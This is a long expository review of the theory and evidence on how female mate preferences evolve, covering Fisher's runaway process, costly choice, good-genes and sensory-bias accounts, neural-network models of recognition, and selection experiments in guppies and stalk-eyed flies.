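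W. D. Hamilton and Marlene Zuk suggested in 1982 that males never all become equally resistant to parasites, because parasites evolve to overcome their hosts' defences. The genes that best resist this decade's parasites may do poorly against the next decade's. If only a healthy male can grow bright plumage, a hen who prefers bright males will keep finding whichever resistance genes currently work, without any change in her preference.

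Rowe and Houle proposed another answer in 1996 that doesn't involve parasites. A male's condition depends on very many genes, and harmful mutations keep appearing in some of them. An ornament that depends on condition reflects all of those genes, so hens always have some heritable differences to choose between.

Good genes can also support a preference where Fisher's process would fail. Kuijper and colleagues imagine a species in which daughters inherit preferences only from their mothers and sons inherit ornaments only from their fathers. Genes for the preference and genes for the ornament could then never become correlated, so Fisher's process could not start. A preference for an indicator could still spread, because females with it would also tend to carry genes for high quality.

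### What a small cost does to Fisher's process

Hens that compare males lose feeding time, expose themselves to predators and may end up without a mate. Lande and Kirkpatrick both left these disadvantages out of their basic models. Mead and Arnold recall that enthusiasm for Fisher's process waned after theoretical studies seemed to show that ornaments would not evolve rapidly if choosing lowered females' fitness.

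Adding a cost to Lande's equations shows why. Suppose that a preference of y multiplies the number of young a hen raises by e^(−ky²/2), so that hens with no preference raise the most. If k = 0.01, a hen with a preference of 1 raises about 0.5% fewer young than an indifferent hen, and a hen with a preference of 2.5 raises about 3% fewer. Direct selection now pushes the preference back towards zero with a force of ky. If G_ff is the genetic variance of the preference, the equations become

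change in z = G_mm·D − G_mf·ky

change in y = G_mf·D − G_ff·ky

When choosy hens raise fewer young, they also pass on fewer of the long-tail genes they carry. The reduction in young therefore appears in the first equation as well, through the genetic correlation between choosiness and long tails.

At rest, both changes must be zero. The second equation then gives D = G_ff·ky/G_mf, and putting this into the first gives

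ky(G_mm·G_ff − G_mf²) = 0

The part in brackets is positive unless the genes for preference and ornament are perfectly correlated. So y must be zero, which makes D zero too, and tails return to θ, the best length for survival. The line of equilibria collapses to one point, where hens have no preference and males have no exaggerated ornament. This happens whatever the size of k. Kuijper and colleagues report the same collapse in Kirkpatrick's two-gene model, where even the slightest loss of fitness from choosing eliminates choice.

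The collapse takes longer when k is smaller. In the earlier example, with G_mf = 0.3, one population settled at y = 2.5 and the other at y = −2.5. If G_ff = 1 and k now rises from zero to 0.01, the first population's preference falls to 0.94 after 50 generations and 0.14 after 100, and the second population's rises towards zero at the same rate. With k = 0.0001, the preferences would take about 3,000 generations to halve. A very small k would therefore abolish the line in principle but leave historical differences between populations in place for a long time.

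A cost doesn't always bring a population to equilibrium, either. With G_mf = 0.7, which produced a runaway before, a cost of k = 0.01 makes preference and ornament swing back and forth across the optimum, further each time. Costs that rise steeply with exaggeration could limit the swings. Kuijper and colleagues describe models in which populations circle the survival optimum forever, without settling on any preference, if the costs of preference and ornament are small enough.

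Mead and Arnold think that biologists gave up on costly choice too early. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* similarly argues that models with costly preferences still produce runaways under a wide range of conditions.

### How mutation can rescue a useless preference

Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee published the best-known reply to the cost objection in 1991. An elaborate ornament needs many genes to work together, so a random mutation is more likely to spoil it than to improve it. Suppose that mutation shortens the average tail by u each generation (as before, the equations leave out a factor of one half, so u is really twice the loss per generation). The first equation becomes

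change in z = G_mm·D − G_mf·ky − u

and the second stays as it was. Setting both changes to zero now gives

y = u·G_mf / [k(G_mm·G_ff − G_mf²)]

As long as mutation tends to shorten tails (u > 0), hens keep some preference for long ones (y > 0). Mutation keeps average tails slightly shorter than the length at which the extra matings from a longer tail would be offset by the extra deaths, so long-tailed males always have a slight advantage. A choosy hen's sons share this advantage, and their extra matings make up for the young she loses by being choosy.

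With k = u = 0.01 and the other values as before, the resting point is at about y = 0.33 and z = 0.55. Both earlier populations converge to it, although they start with opposite preferences.

| Generation | y, first population | z, first population | y, second population | z, second population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 5.00 | −2.50 | −5.00 |
| 50 | 1.10 | 2.57 | −0.78 | −2.28 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
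| 200 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

At equilibrium, hens choose males whose tails are longer than is best for survival and reveal nothing about health, even though being choosy reduces the hens' own survival or fertility. The preference is useless but not contingent, because every population with these parameters evolves it. Its direction depends on the direction of mutation, so if mutation tended to lengthen tails, hens would end up preferring short ones.

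The argument about accidental goals depends on preferences being both useless and contingent. Preferences in Lande's original model are both, but with biased mutation a preference can be useless without being contingent. So a biologist who finds a useless preference can't conclude that a different history would have produced a different one.

Migration could have the same effect as mutation. Kuijper and colleagues cite a 2000 model by Day in which males with smaller ornaments keep arriving from elsewhere. Their arrival continually reduces average ornament size, so exaggerated ornaments and a preference that directly reduces female fitness can both persist.

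### Whether selection through offspring is too weak to matter

Good genes and attractive sons both favour a preference indirectly, through a hen's offspring. Mark Kirkpatrick and Nick Barton argued in 1997 that such selection is usually feeble. They estimated how far good genes could shift the average preference in one generation:

change in preference = ½ · ρ · r · h_T · √G_W · h_P²

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between females' preferences and their mates' ornaments, and r is the genetic correlation between ornament and fitness. The heritabilities of ornament and preference are h_T² and h_P², and G_W is the genetic variance in fitness. Even with both correlations set to their maximum of 1, Kirkpatrick and Barton concluded that the change was unlikely to exceed 0.035 standard deviations of the preference per generation. They said direct selection on other traits could be more than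 ten times as strong, so it might overwhelm any effect of good genes. Kuijper and colleagues drew on this work when they wrote that theory predicts few cases of sexual selection driven only by indirect benefits.

Fry (2022), in *A reexamination of theoretical arguments that indirect selection on mate preference*, accepted the formula but disputed the comparison with direct selection. Kirkpatrick and Barton had inferred the strength of direct selection from published rates of evolution. Fry repeated the calculation with the average rates. The fastest was only 0.015 standard deviations per generation, for mammals that had colonised new places within the past 300 years, and the rate for mammals since the last ice age was 0.00015. An indirect effect a hundred times weaker than Kirkpatrick and Barton's upper limit would still be larger than the post-ice-age rate.

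Long-term averages probably understate direct selection, because a trait that grows for one century and shrinks over the next shows little net change. So although Fry's figures remove the main evidence that indirect selection is unusually weak, they don't show that it is strong.

A simpler argument is that indirect selection must be weaker because it works through an imperfect genetic correlation, while direct selection does not. Fry replies that direct benefits also depend on a chain of imperfect links. The hen has to find a male with the ornament she prefers, the ornament has to correlate with good parenting, and good parenting has to benefit the brood. Biologists usually represent the whole chain with a single number, which may make it look stronger than it is.

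Fry wrote out the chains for direct and genetic benefits and found that their relative strength depended on the species. Direct benefits could well matter more where males defend feeding territories and care for their young. At a lek, where a male meets a hen only briefly, genetic benefits are likely to matter at least as much. This supports the good-genes account most in lekking species, which have some of the most extravagant ornaments. It supports Fisher's runaway account less, because Fry agrees that the runaway is especially sensitive to any fitness females lose by searching for a mate.

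### Fashions and free riders

If being choosy lowers a female's fitness, choosiness can last only while males keep differing from one another. Ryabko, Vaca and Pazoca (2023) propose in *Beauty beacon* that a changing fashion could maintain these differences. They imagine a genie who shows every female the same picture of the ideal male and occasionally changes it. Females who follow the fashion choose the male most like the picture. In nature, anything unpredictable that all the females can observe, such as the weather, could replace the picture, as long as their genes make them translate it into the same ideal.

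The simulation had 2,000 animals, and each male's ornament had 100 features that could be on or off. Females that followed the fashion inspected 20 males before mating and faced an extra risk of death, while the others mated at random without that risk. If the fashion was already well established at the start, more than 70% of females on average still followed it after 5,000 generations, even when it killed 37% of its followers in each generation. If no female followed it at the start, the fashion could still emerge and persist when it killed up to 30% of its followers.

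In another test, Ryabko and colleagues changed the ideal completely every 300 generations. The share of fashionable females jumped after each change, then fell as males came to match the new ideal. Males differed most in attractiveness during this transition, which was also when choosing brought the greatest benefit. The fashion also withstood much larger fitness losses than biased mutation did, even though the comparison set biased mutation at its most favourable strength, which was quite unrealistic.

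Ryabko and colleagues acknowledge that these costs are too high to be biologically plausible; they meant to show how strong the effect could be. The results also depend on generous assumptions. If females inspect five males instead of 20, the cost at which half of them still follow the fashion falls from 37% to 20%. It falls further, to 14%, if they must work out the ideal from the males around them, without a public picture of it. The main runs assumed that one in a hundred ornament genes mutates each generation, which is probably too many. Nobody has yet identified a real species whose females follow such a signal. If one exists, its tastes are useless and contingent, but they change over time, and only the habit of following the fashion persists.

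*The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality* (Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones, 2022) describes a simulation that Ryabko and colleagues cite, in which arbitrary and informative ornaments evolved side by side. Having a preference carried no penalty in itself, but each extra male a female inspected reduced her fecundity. The number of young she could raise was proportional to 1 − km², where m is the average number of extra males she inspected. Inspecting five extra males would reduce that number by 0.25% at k = 0.0001 and by 25% at k = 0.01.

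When every ornament was arbitrary, females largely stopped searching once k, the penalty for searching, rose above 0.0001, and ornaments stayed negligible. When the ornaments depended on male quality, females kept searching even with k as high as 0.01, though less than they did when the penalty was small. In simulations with both kinds of ornament, the informative ones kept females searching, and the arbitrary ones became exaggerated as well. A female already comparing males for a useful reason can also favor an arbitrary ornament at no further penalty. Henshaw and colleagues describe the arbitrary ornaments as piggybacking on the search.

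Chance affected which ornaments evolved. Preferences for ornaments that no male yet had could drift freely, because females could not act on them. If mutation later produced one of those ornaments, its success depended partly on the preference females had by then. Overall, though, females came to prefer informative ornaments more often than arbitrary ones.

Even the informative ornaments didn't spread only because they revealed quality. Henshaw and colleagues simulated one such ornament and measured selection on the genes for preferring it. Selection in males, where those genes were associated with mating success, was about as strong as selection in females, where they were associated with high quality. Attractive sons therefore contributed about as much as good genes to selection for the preference.

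A species can therefore have useful and useless preferences at the same time, and a single preference can spread because of both kinds of benefit. Gerald Borgia, a biologist known for research on bowerbirds, objected in a review of Prum's book *The Evolution of Beauty* that Prum treats the dispute as having only two sides, arbitrary beauty and good genes. A hen's preference may instead help her avoid a male's parasites, a direct benefit for which Price and colleagues cite Borgia's earlier work, or it may come from eyes and ears that evolved for something other than choosing mates. Because of these alternatives, a failure to find good genes is weaker evidence for the null model of arbitrary beauty than it would be if good genes were the only other explanation.

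## The sensory bias view that preferences are left over from perception

Animals used their eyes, ears and brains to find food and avoid predators long before ornaments evolved, and these organs respond more strongly to some colours, shapes and sounds than to others. On the sensory bias account, females already have these responses, and males later evolve ornaments that happen to trigger them, whether or not the ornaments reveal anything about the males.

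The biologist Michael Ryan, who helped develop this idea around 1990, explains in Nautilus' *The Mate Selection Trapdoor* (2017) why ornaments evolve more easily when females are already biased toward them. Suppose a mutation gives a male blackbird a red badge that predators notice. If no female likes red, the mutation will probably die out before another mutation makes females like it. But if females already respond to red, the badge attracts mates from the first generation.

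Frame and Servedio (2012), in *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias*, distinguish two origins for such a bias. Adaptive biases were favoured by natural selection for a purpose other than mating, such as finding food. Hidden preferences were never favoured by selection and are side effects of how the animal's body works. (Ryan uses "hidden" more loosely, for any preference that has no ornament to act on yet.) Only adaptive biases therefore have a functional target.

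### Attraction to food and eggs

Wild guppies in Trinidad eat orange fruit that falls into their streams. Males have orange spots, and females in many populations prefer males with more orange. In 2002 Helen Rodd and colleagues tested whether this preference was connected to eating orange fruit. They showed guppies small coloured objects outside courtship, and both sexes responded more to orange objects than to objects of other colours. Across populations, attraction to orange objects accounted for 94% of the variation in how strongly females preferred orange males.

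A correlation between populations doesn't show which attraction came first. But males don't choose orange mates, and they were drawn to orange objects too. This fits an origin in feeding better than one in courtship. *Color vision varies more among populations than among species of live-bearing fish* reports that guppies from populations with a stronger preference for orange males also produce more of the eye proteins that detect long wavelengths, at the red end of the spectrum.

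Herdegen-Radwan (2022), in *Can female guppies learn to like male colours?*, tested directly whether associating a colour with food changes which males females prefer. She trained some females to associate food with orange and others with black, then showed them videos of males with altered spots. The females' preferences shifted towards the colour they had been trained on. So a colour preference learned from food can carry over to mates within one lifetime. If wild guppies learn their preference this way, it will change when their diet does, without any genetic change.

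Eggs can have the same effect as food. Males in about 1,500 species of cichlid fish have spots on the anal fin that look like eggs. Egger, Klaefiger and colleagues (2011), in *A Sensory Bias Has Triggered the Evolution of Egg-Spots in Cichlid Fishes*, tested females from an early-branching species whose males lack them. The females preferred computer images of males with added egg-spots to images of ordinary males.

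Another way to find a bias from outside mating is to test females who aren't looking for a mate. Male fiddler crabs court by waving a large claw. In *Why do ovigerous females approach courting males?*, Chou and Backwell (2016) offered robotic claws to females searching for mates and to females who were already carrying eggs and only needed a burrow. Both groups preferred the faster of two waves, probably just because it is easier to see. The mate-searchers chose it 35 times out of 44, and the egg-carriers 24 times out of 34.

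Chou and Backwell argue that a preference for males who start waving slightly before their neighbours is different, because only the mate-searchers showed it clearly. The basic comparison supports this only weakly, since 67% of mate-searchers and 62% of egg-carriers chose the leader. The difference was much larger when the leader was twice as far away as the follower, with 12 of 22 mate-searchers but only three of 20 egg-carriers still choosing the leader. Some of a species' mating preferences may therefore be left over from other tasks, while others evolved for choosing mates.

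### Swordtails and their family tree

Swordtails are freshwater fish of the genus *Xiphophorus* whose males have a sword, a coloured extension of the lower edge of the tail fin. Males of other species in the genus, called platyfish, have none. In 1990 Alexandra Basolo attached artificial swords to male platyfish. Female platyfish preferred these males to normal males of their own species, as measured by how long they spent near them.

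Nobody can test the preferences of an extinct ancestor, so biologists infer them from living species and a family tree. The tree that most biologists accepted in 1990 put platyfish on the oldest branches. It implied that the genus began without swords and that platyfish females preferred a trait their lineage had never had.

Later trees suggested instead that the common ancestor of swordtails and platyfish had a sword. *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies* (Kang, Schartl and colleagues, 2013) used DNA from all 26 known species and estimated the probability at 92% to more than 99%, depending on what counted as a sword. A different method, which looks for the history with the fewest changes, gave ambiguous answers under some definitions but never favoured a swordless ancestor. Platyfish probably lost their swords, and the females may have kept a preference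 that had evolved along with the swords.

Basolo later found that females of *Priapella*, a closely related genus in which no male has a sword, also preferred males with swords. This result largely avoids the objection. Kang and colleagues accept that it supports a preference older than the sword, even though their tree undermines the original argument from platyfish. The sensory bias explanation of swordtails is therefore still supported, but by less evidence. The preference could have evolved separately in the two genera, and biologists aren't certain which fish are the closest relatives of *Xiphophorus*.

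It's also unclear which trait the bias favors. Preising, Gunn and colleagues note in *Recurrent evolution of small body size and loss of the sword ornament* (2024) that females prefer larger males in the *Xiphophorus* species tested so far. A sword makes a male look longer, so it may exploit a general preference for larger males.

### The túngara frog's chuck

Male túngara frogs call to females at night from shallow pools. According to *Development of Communication Behaviour*, the basic call is a whine that lasts about a third of a second and falls from roughly 1,000 to 400 hertz. A male can add up to seven chucks, much shorter bursts with most of their energy above 1,500 hertz. Researchers measure preferences by playing different calls from two loudspeakers and recording which one a female approaches. *Cadences of the collective* gives the usual figure, that calls with chucks are five times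 as attractive as whines alone.

Most species related to the túngara frog call with a whine but no chucks. In the early 1990s Ryan and Stanley Rand added túngara chucks to the calls of one of these species and found that its females preferred the altered calls. If both species inherited this preference from a common ancestor, the preference evolved before the chuck did.

Santiago Ron re-examined this argument in 2008 with a revised family tree and tests on more species, and found that the evidence no longer clearly showed the preference evolving before the chuck. Some other species in the group also make complex calls, which makes it harder to say when such calls began. Whether the preference came first is now less certain for the frogs than for the swordtails.

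Ryan and colleagues also found evidence for a bias that doesn't depend on the tree. In 31 experiments, they replaced the chuck with other sounds, including white noise, the calls of other species, and bells and whistles, and females found many of them attractive. Ryan concludes that other sounds might have worked just as well and that the chuck evolved first by luck. If so, the females' bias made some addition to the whine likely, but chance played a large part in which one evolved.

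Nobody has fully explained the bias. One proposal is that females respond to the total sound energy in a call. *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation* reports no stronger activity in any of the eleven brain regions examined when females heard chucks, although half an hour of playback may have pushed the response to calls with and without chucks to its maximum. The preference may matter less outside the laboratory. *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness* reports that changing the chucks had no direct effect on females' choices in a setting where biting midges could also affect the frogs.

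### Ornaments that no relative has

Researchers can avoid most of the trouble with family trees by inventing an ornament. None of the 120 or so species of grassfinch has a crest. For *A Taste for the Beautiful*, Burley and Symanski (1998) fitted zebra finches and long-tailed finches with artificial crests and let birds of the opposite sex choose among them. Birds of both species preferred mates with white crests. The preference hadn't faded after 12 weeks, the longest period tested, so it wasn't just a brief reaction to something new.

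Burley and Symanski found no preference for the other crest colours they studied, and *Sex-Specific Audience Effect in the Context of Mate Choice in Zebra Finches* reports that zebra finches have no latent preference for a red feather on the forehead. The bias is therefore specific, even though no grassfinch ancestor is known to have had a crest. But the crest experiment can't show whether the bias is a hidden preference in the strict sense, because white might matter to finches in some other part of their lives.

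Female mosquitofish are less particular. James Gould and colleagues tested them in 29 experiments, using model males with stretched tails, shark-like fins, swords, speckles and other changes. According to Nautilus, the females preferred the altered model to the normal one in almost every comparison. Real male mosquitofish are drab, so these preferences have not been enough to produce ornaments in the species.

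### Networks selected only to recognise mates

Researchers can know everything that selection has favoured in a simulation, which they never can with real animals. In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, Enquist and Arak (1993) represented females by artificial neural networks, programs made of simple connected units that add up their inputs and pass on a signal. Each network received a crude image of a male bird, and the strength of its output represented the female's response.

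According to India Environment Portal's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, the networks had to respond strongly to males with long tails and weakly to males with short ones, and a procedure that imitated natural selection kept the networks that did this best. Enquist and Arak then presented new shapes, some of which produced a stronger response than the males the networks had evolved to recognise. The preference for exaggerated males emerged even though selection had acted only on recognition. Enquist and Arak concluded that biases of this kind are inevitable in recognition systems and may be enough to explain extravagant ornaments.

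A network with a single unit shows how this can happen. Suppose its response to a tail of length t is

response = 1/(1 + e^(3 − t))

The network's response is 0.27 to a tail of length 2 and 0.73 to a tail of length 4, so it distinguishes short-tailed males from long-tailed ones. Its response to a tail of length 6 is 0.95, although no such male appeared during selection. A network whose response peaked at 4 and then fell could have done the original task equally well. The network's design, rather than selection on two lengths, therefore determines its response to other lengths.

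Rufus Johnstone used neural networks in 1994 to explain why many animals prefer symmetrical mates. Biologists had often treated symmetry as a sign of good health. The networks evolved only to recognise males whose left and right sides varied at random, and they came to prefer symmetrical males even though symmetry was unrelated to the males' quality.

A network that responds most strongly to whatever is closest to the average will favor symmetry, because random differences between left and right cancel out in the average. Suppose half the males have tail feathers of length 5 on the left and 3 on the right, and the other half have the reverse. The average male has 4 on both sides, so the network will respond more strongly to a male with that symmetrical tail than to any male it was trained on. Swaddle (2004) found that European starlings developed a preference for symmetry in this way, as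 a by-product of learning to respond to a set of patterns.

In *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995), Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford argued that such simple networks may differ in important ways from the recognition systems of real animals, and so can't establish general principles of perception. They also doubted the comparison with peak shift, in which an animal trained to tell two stimuli apart responds most strongly to a stimulus beyond the rewarded one. The single-unit example illustrates one possible difference, since its response keeps rising with tail length, while in peak shift the response reaches a maximum and then declines.

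In related simulations, networks had seemed to prefer complex symmetrical patterns. When other modellers relaxed the assumptions of those simulations, their networks preferred uniform patterns, which only happen to be symmetrical. Researchers can therefore misdescribe an unplanned preference even in a network of a few dozen units whose every connection they can inspect.

The criticisms don't overturn the basic result that selecting a network for one task can also give it strong responses that nobody selected for. No other work on mate choice resembles the training of an artificial system as closely. But a preference in these networks is only a larger output for one image than for another. The networks didn't plan or pursue anything, and we can infer little about a bird's biases from theirs.

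### What happens to a bias once males exploit it

A bias from feeding or perception need not be a good guide to mates. Ryan imagines that the most orange male guppies carry the most parasites, so females attracted to them tend to become infected. The bias could still persist if attraction to orange helped females find enough fruit, because selection would act on the bias's total effect.

Ryan thinks such harm is rare. He and Molly Cummings reviewed hundreds of cases in which males had evolved ornaments that exploit existing biases, and most of the preferences seemed to help females find a mate. Female túngara frogs choose faster between a whine with a chuck and a plain whine than between two plain whines, and they remember the location of a call better if it has several chucks. A shorter search exposes them to predators for less time. A bias that began outside mating can therefore become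 useful in mating by helping a female find a male quickly, even though it doesn't help her judge his quality.

Burley and Symanski suggest that many ornaments first spread because females happened to like them, and only later came to indicate a male's quality.

In a model by Frame and Servedio, Fisher's process barely strengthened a sensory bias that males evolved to exploit. All females in the model preferred conspicuous males, and Frame and Servedio introduced a gene that made this preference stronger. The gene's frequency rose by no more than a quarter of a percentage point in 10,000 generations. Because every female already had the preference, nearly all males ended up with the same version of the ornament, which left almost no variation for the new gene to become associated with.

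The gene did spread when the population consisted of two partly separate groups, with blue males more conspicuous in one habitat and yellow males in the other. Migration preserved both colours, and most young stayed where they were born, so genes for a stronger preference could become associated with the locally favoured colour. Genes that weakened the preference did not spread in any version of the model. Frame and Servedio conclude that indirect selection seldom strengthens a sensory bias and does not remove one. They deliberately left out direct selection, such as the effects of a longer search for a mate.

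Fry, whose comparison of direct and indirect benefits appeared earlier, objects that direct selection should eventually correct a harmful bias. Let f be a female's attraction to orange food and p her attraction to orange mates, and suppose that each has its own best value. If S_f and S_p are the forces of selection pulling them towards those values, then each generation

change in p = G_pp·S_p + G_pf·S_f

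change in f = G_pf·S_p + G_ff·S_f

Here G_pp and G_ff are the genetic variances of the two attractions, and G_pf is their genetic covariance, which is high if the same genes affect both. Unless the genetic correlation is perfect, both changes can be zero only when both forces are zero. Evolution therefore stops only when females have both the best attraction to food and the best attraction to mates.

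Suppose both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.8, and each force is 1% of the distance to the best value. Both attractions start at their best value of zero. Then a new fruit appears, which raises the best value of f to 1 and leaves the best value of p at zero. Attraction to orange mates rises as a side effect and reaches 0.34 after about 140 generations. By then females find the fruit fairly well, and selection from feeding has weakened. Selection on mate choice gradually separates the two attractions, and after 1,000 generations p has fallen to 0.07.

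Showing that a sensory bias is keeping females from choosing the best mates therefore requires evidence of both a genetic correlation between mate choice and the other behaviour and continuing selection on that behaviour. Fry considers this requirement a greater theoretical weakness than any in the rival accounts. Food and predators keep changing, though, so selection on the other behaviour may often continue. Endler and Basolo (1998) also argue that sensory systems keep evolving as environments change.

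Fry also assumes that some preferences are better for the chooser than others. If a female's choice of mate doesn't affect her fitness, S_p is always zero in the example, and p rises to 0.8 and stays there after feeding has reached its optimum. A useless preference is therefore most likely to persist when it is harmless, as on Lande's line of equilibria.

In the genus *Xiphophorus*, platyfish males lost their swords, perhaps because swords attract predators and slow the males down, but the females seem to have kept their preference for them. Females of *Xiphophorus birchmanni*, whose males also have no proper sword, instead prefer their own males to males of other species with swords. Kang and colleagues cite this as evidence that the preference can change.

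### Receiver bias as the null model

In *Endless forms of sexual selection*, Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019) propose that sensory bias should replace Fisher's process as the null model of sexual selection. Prum uses Lande and Kirkpatrick's work on Fisher's process as that null model. Lindsay and colleagues use the wider term "receiver bias" for any bias in how an animal responds to a signal, whether it comes from the sense organs, processing in the brain or learning.

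Their main argument is that a receiver bias can both start and drive the exaggeration of an ornament without any genetic correlation. This is consistent with the earlier equations, in which hens with a constant taste lengthened tails even when G_mf was zero. A receiver bias also explains conspicuous signals outside mate choice, such as those that flowers use to attract pollinators, poisonous animals use to warn off predators and males use to intimidate rivals. The genes for these signals don't have to be inherited together with genes for the response.

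The proposal is attractive because it makes testable predictions. If a bias came before the ornament, it should appear in related species without the ornament, or in situations unrelated to mating, as with the guppies and the fiddler crabs. Fisher's process predicts neither. But "any biased response" is so broad that almost every preference would fit it if researchers stopped asking where the bias came from. Lindsay and colleagues complain that the terms in this field are confused, and that researchers often can't say whether a bias is inborn or learned.

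If Lindsay and colleagues are right, a biologist who finds no benefit to the chooser should look for an explanation in the animal's senses, brain or past experience instead of defaulting to Prum's presumption of arbitrary beauty.

### How arbitrary a leftover preference is

If Rodd and colleagues are right, female guppies like orange males because of a useful attraction to orange fruit. The preference is arbitrary in the sense that it didn't come from any benefit of choosing orange mates. But it isn't very contingent, since other fish that depended on orange fruit would probably evolve or learn a similar preference. History matters mainly through diet, so anyone who knew what guppies ate could have made a reasonable guess about which males they would like.

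Hidden preferences are arbitrary in a stronger sense, because what they favour had no function in any context. But they need not be accidents of history. If every network that averages its experience prefers symmetry, that preference is a predictable result of recognising things that way. The finches' taste for white crests may be less predictable, but researchers can't tell without knowing where it came from.

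The ornament can depend more on chance than the preference behind it does. Many different ornaments could satisfy a broad bias, and whichever suitable mutation arises first may spread, as Ryan suspects happened with the chuck. Two populations with exactly the same bias could therefore end up with different songs or colours, so differences between their males would not show that the females had ever had different preferences.

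## Which account the field and laboratory evidence supports

The three accounts make many of the same predictions, so evidence that hens prefer long tails and that sons inherit tail length from their fathers does not show why the preference exists. Fisher's process requires both facts, but hens would also prefer long tails if those tails indicated good health or happened to appeal to their eyes.

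| Observation | Fisher's process | Indicator account | Sensory bias account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic correlation between ornament and preference | Required | Expected | Possible but not required |
| Attractive fathers have attractive sons | Required | Expected in most versions | Expected |
| Attractive fathers have healthier offspring | Not expected | Expected if the benefit is genetic | Not expected |
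| Attractive males provide more food, care or safety | Not expected | Expected if the benefit is direct | Not expected |
| Females prefer an ornament that their ancestors never saw | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

As Mead and Arnold argued, a genetic correlation between female preference and male trait can arise under the other accounts as well as Fisher's, so finding one shows only that Fisher's process can operate in a species. Failing to find one counts against the process if the study could have detected it.

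### Breeding for ornaments and testing preferences

A breeding experiment can test Lande's equations. If a breeder selects males by their ornaments, the average ornament should change in proportion to G_mm and the average preference in proportion to G_mf. So for each unit of change in the ornament, the preference should change by G_mf/G_mm, even though the breeder does not select females by their preferences. With the values in the earlier stable example, increasing the average tail length by one unit would raise the average preference by 0.3.

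In 1994, Anne Houde bred some lines of guppies from males with a lot of orange and others from males with little. The females' preference for orange shifted in the same direction as the males' colour. Sato and Kawata (2020), in *Genetic segregation for male body coloration and female mate preference*, count one other guppy experiment that agreed with Houde's and one that did not.

Stalk-eyed flies have eyes at the ends of long stalks, and females normally prefer males with long eye spans. Wilkinson and Reillo (1994), in *Female choice response to artificial selection on an exaggerated male trait*, bred flies for 13 generations from males with either unusually long or short eye spans for their body size. Females from the long-span and unselected lines still preferred long eye spans, but selection on males alone had reversed the preference of females from the short-span lines.

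This is good evidence of a genetic correlation, but it doesn't show that a runaway produced the stalks. Wilkinson and colleagues (1998) found in *Male eye span in stalk-eyed flies indicates genetic quality* that eye span in the same flies is also an indicator. Some males carry a "selfish" X chromosome that ends up in more than half of their sperm, so they father mostly daughters. Males with long eye spans tend to have genes that suppress this effect. Where the selfish chromosome has made males scarce, sons have more mates available than daughters do, so a female who chooses a long-span male gains by having more sons. This species therefore provides some of the best evidence both for the correlation that Fisher needed and for good genes.

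Hall, Lindholm and Brooks (2004), in *Direct selection on male attractiveness and female preference*, ran a more demanding experiment on guppies. They let the females' behaviour in mate-choice trials determine which males counted as attractive, rather than choosing an ornament in advance. They bred two lines from the most attractive males, two from the least attractive and two from the females with the strongest preference for attractive males, and kept two unselected lines for comparison. Over three generations they tested between 234 and 290 fish in each selected line and bred from roughly half to two-thirds of them.

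Neither male attractiveness nor female preference responded to selection. Based on earlier heritability estimates for this population, attractiveness should have shifted by 0.34 to 0.58 standard deviations. Instead, it fell by 0.02 in the lines bred from attractive males and rose by 0.03 in the lines bred from unattractive ones. The realised heritability of female preference (the change achieved divided by the selection applied) was −0.07, with a standard error of 0.13.

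The result for attractiveness is more convincing than the one for preference, because the observed changes were at least three standard errors away from the predicted ones. For preference, the uncertainty is large enough that the true heritability could be about 0.1, but an earlier study of the same population also estimated it at about zero. If females don't differ genetically in their preferences, the preferences can't evolve for now, by Fisher's process or any other.

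Hall and colleagues suggest several reasons why attractiveness did not change. A male in this population can be attractive in at least three ways, by having a lot of orange, a lot of iridescence or a large tail, so selection for attractiveness may have pushed different lines in different directions. Most of the ornaments vary genetically, but little of that variation is in the combinations of ornaments that females favour. An earlier calculation predicted that one generation of sexual selection would change an ornament by only 1% to 6% of a standard deviation.

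Genes that make sons attractive may also make daughters less fertile. Females in the lines bred from unattractive males were the most fecund, and females in the lines bred for strong preferences were the least. Across the eight lines, the correlation between average attractiveness and average fecundity was −0.69. Eight lines is a small sample, but if the trade-off is real, it would work against both Fisher's process and good genes, because females that had attractive sons would also have less fertile daughters.

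Sato and Kawata's own experiment can't show whether selection on one trait changes the other through a genetic link, because they selected females for their preferences as well as males for their colour. They did so to produce contrasting fish for a search for the genes involved. They started with 85 male and 82 female guppies descended from fish caught in Okinawa, and bred a high line and a low line from the 15 most extreme fish of each sex in each direction. After three generations, the average orange area had risen by 111% in the high line and fallen by 16% in the low line. Females in the high line responded more strongly to orange than those in the low line, but the response had fallen in both, by 5% in the high line and 25% in the low line. With only one line in each direction and no unselected line, chance could account for some of the difference.

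### Why the genetic correlation is hard to find

Most attempts to find the correlation have failed. In *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection*, Greenfield, Alem and colleagues (2014) combined the published estimates in a meta-analysis. They found significant positive correlations in fewer than 20% of species, and the weighted average was only slightly positive. None of the thorough studies that covered several subgroups of a species found a significant positive correlation.

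The studies may have been too small. Sharma, Wilson and Hosken (2016), in *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection*, argue that this is almost certainly why the studies so often failed to rule out a correlation of zero. Their calculations suggest that datasets may need to be about ten times as large as most of those published.

The simulations by Roff and Fairbairn described earlier mostly produced genetic correlations below 0.2, which are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting even an ordinary correlation of 0.2, a researcher needs about 190 independent pairs of measurements, or about 780 for a correlation of 0.1. Genetic correlations need even more data, because researchers have to infer them from resemblances between relatives, and a female's preference is hard to measure accurately from a few trials.

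The standard experiments may also destroy the correlation they are meant to measure. Hosken and Wilson point out in *The problem of measuring trait-preference correlations without disrupting them* that researchers usually estimate genetic correlations by assigning females to males at random and comparing the offspring. This works well when a single gene affects both traits. But Fisher's correlation exists because females choose their mates, which random assignment prevents.

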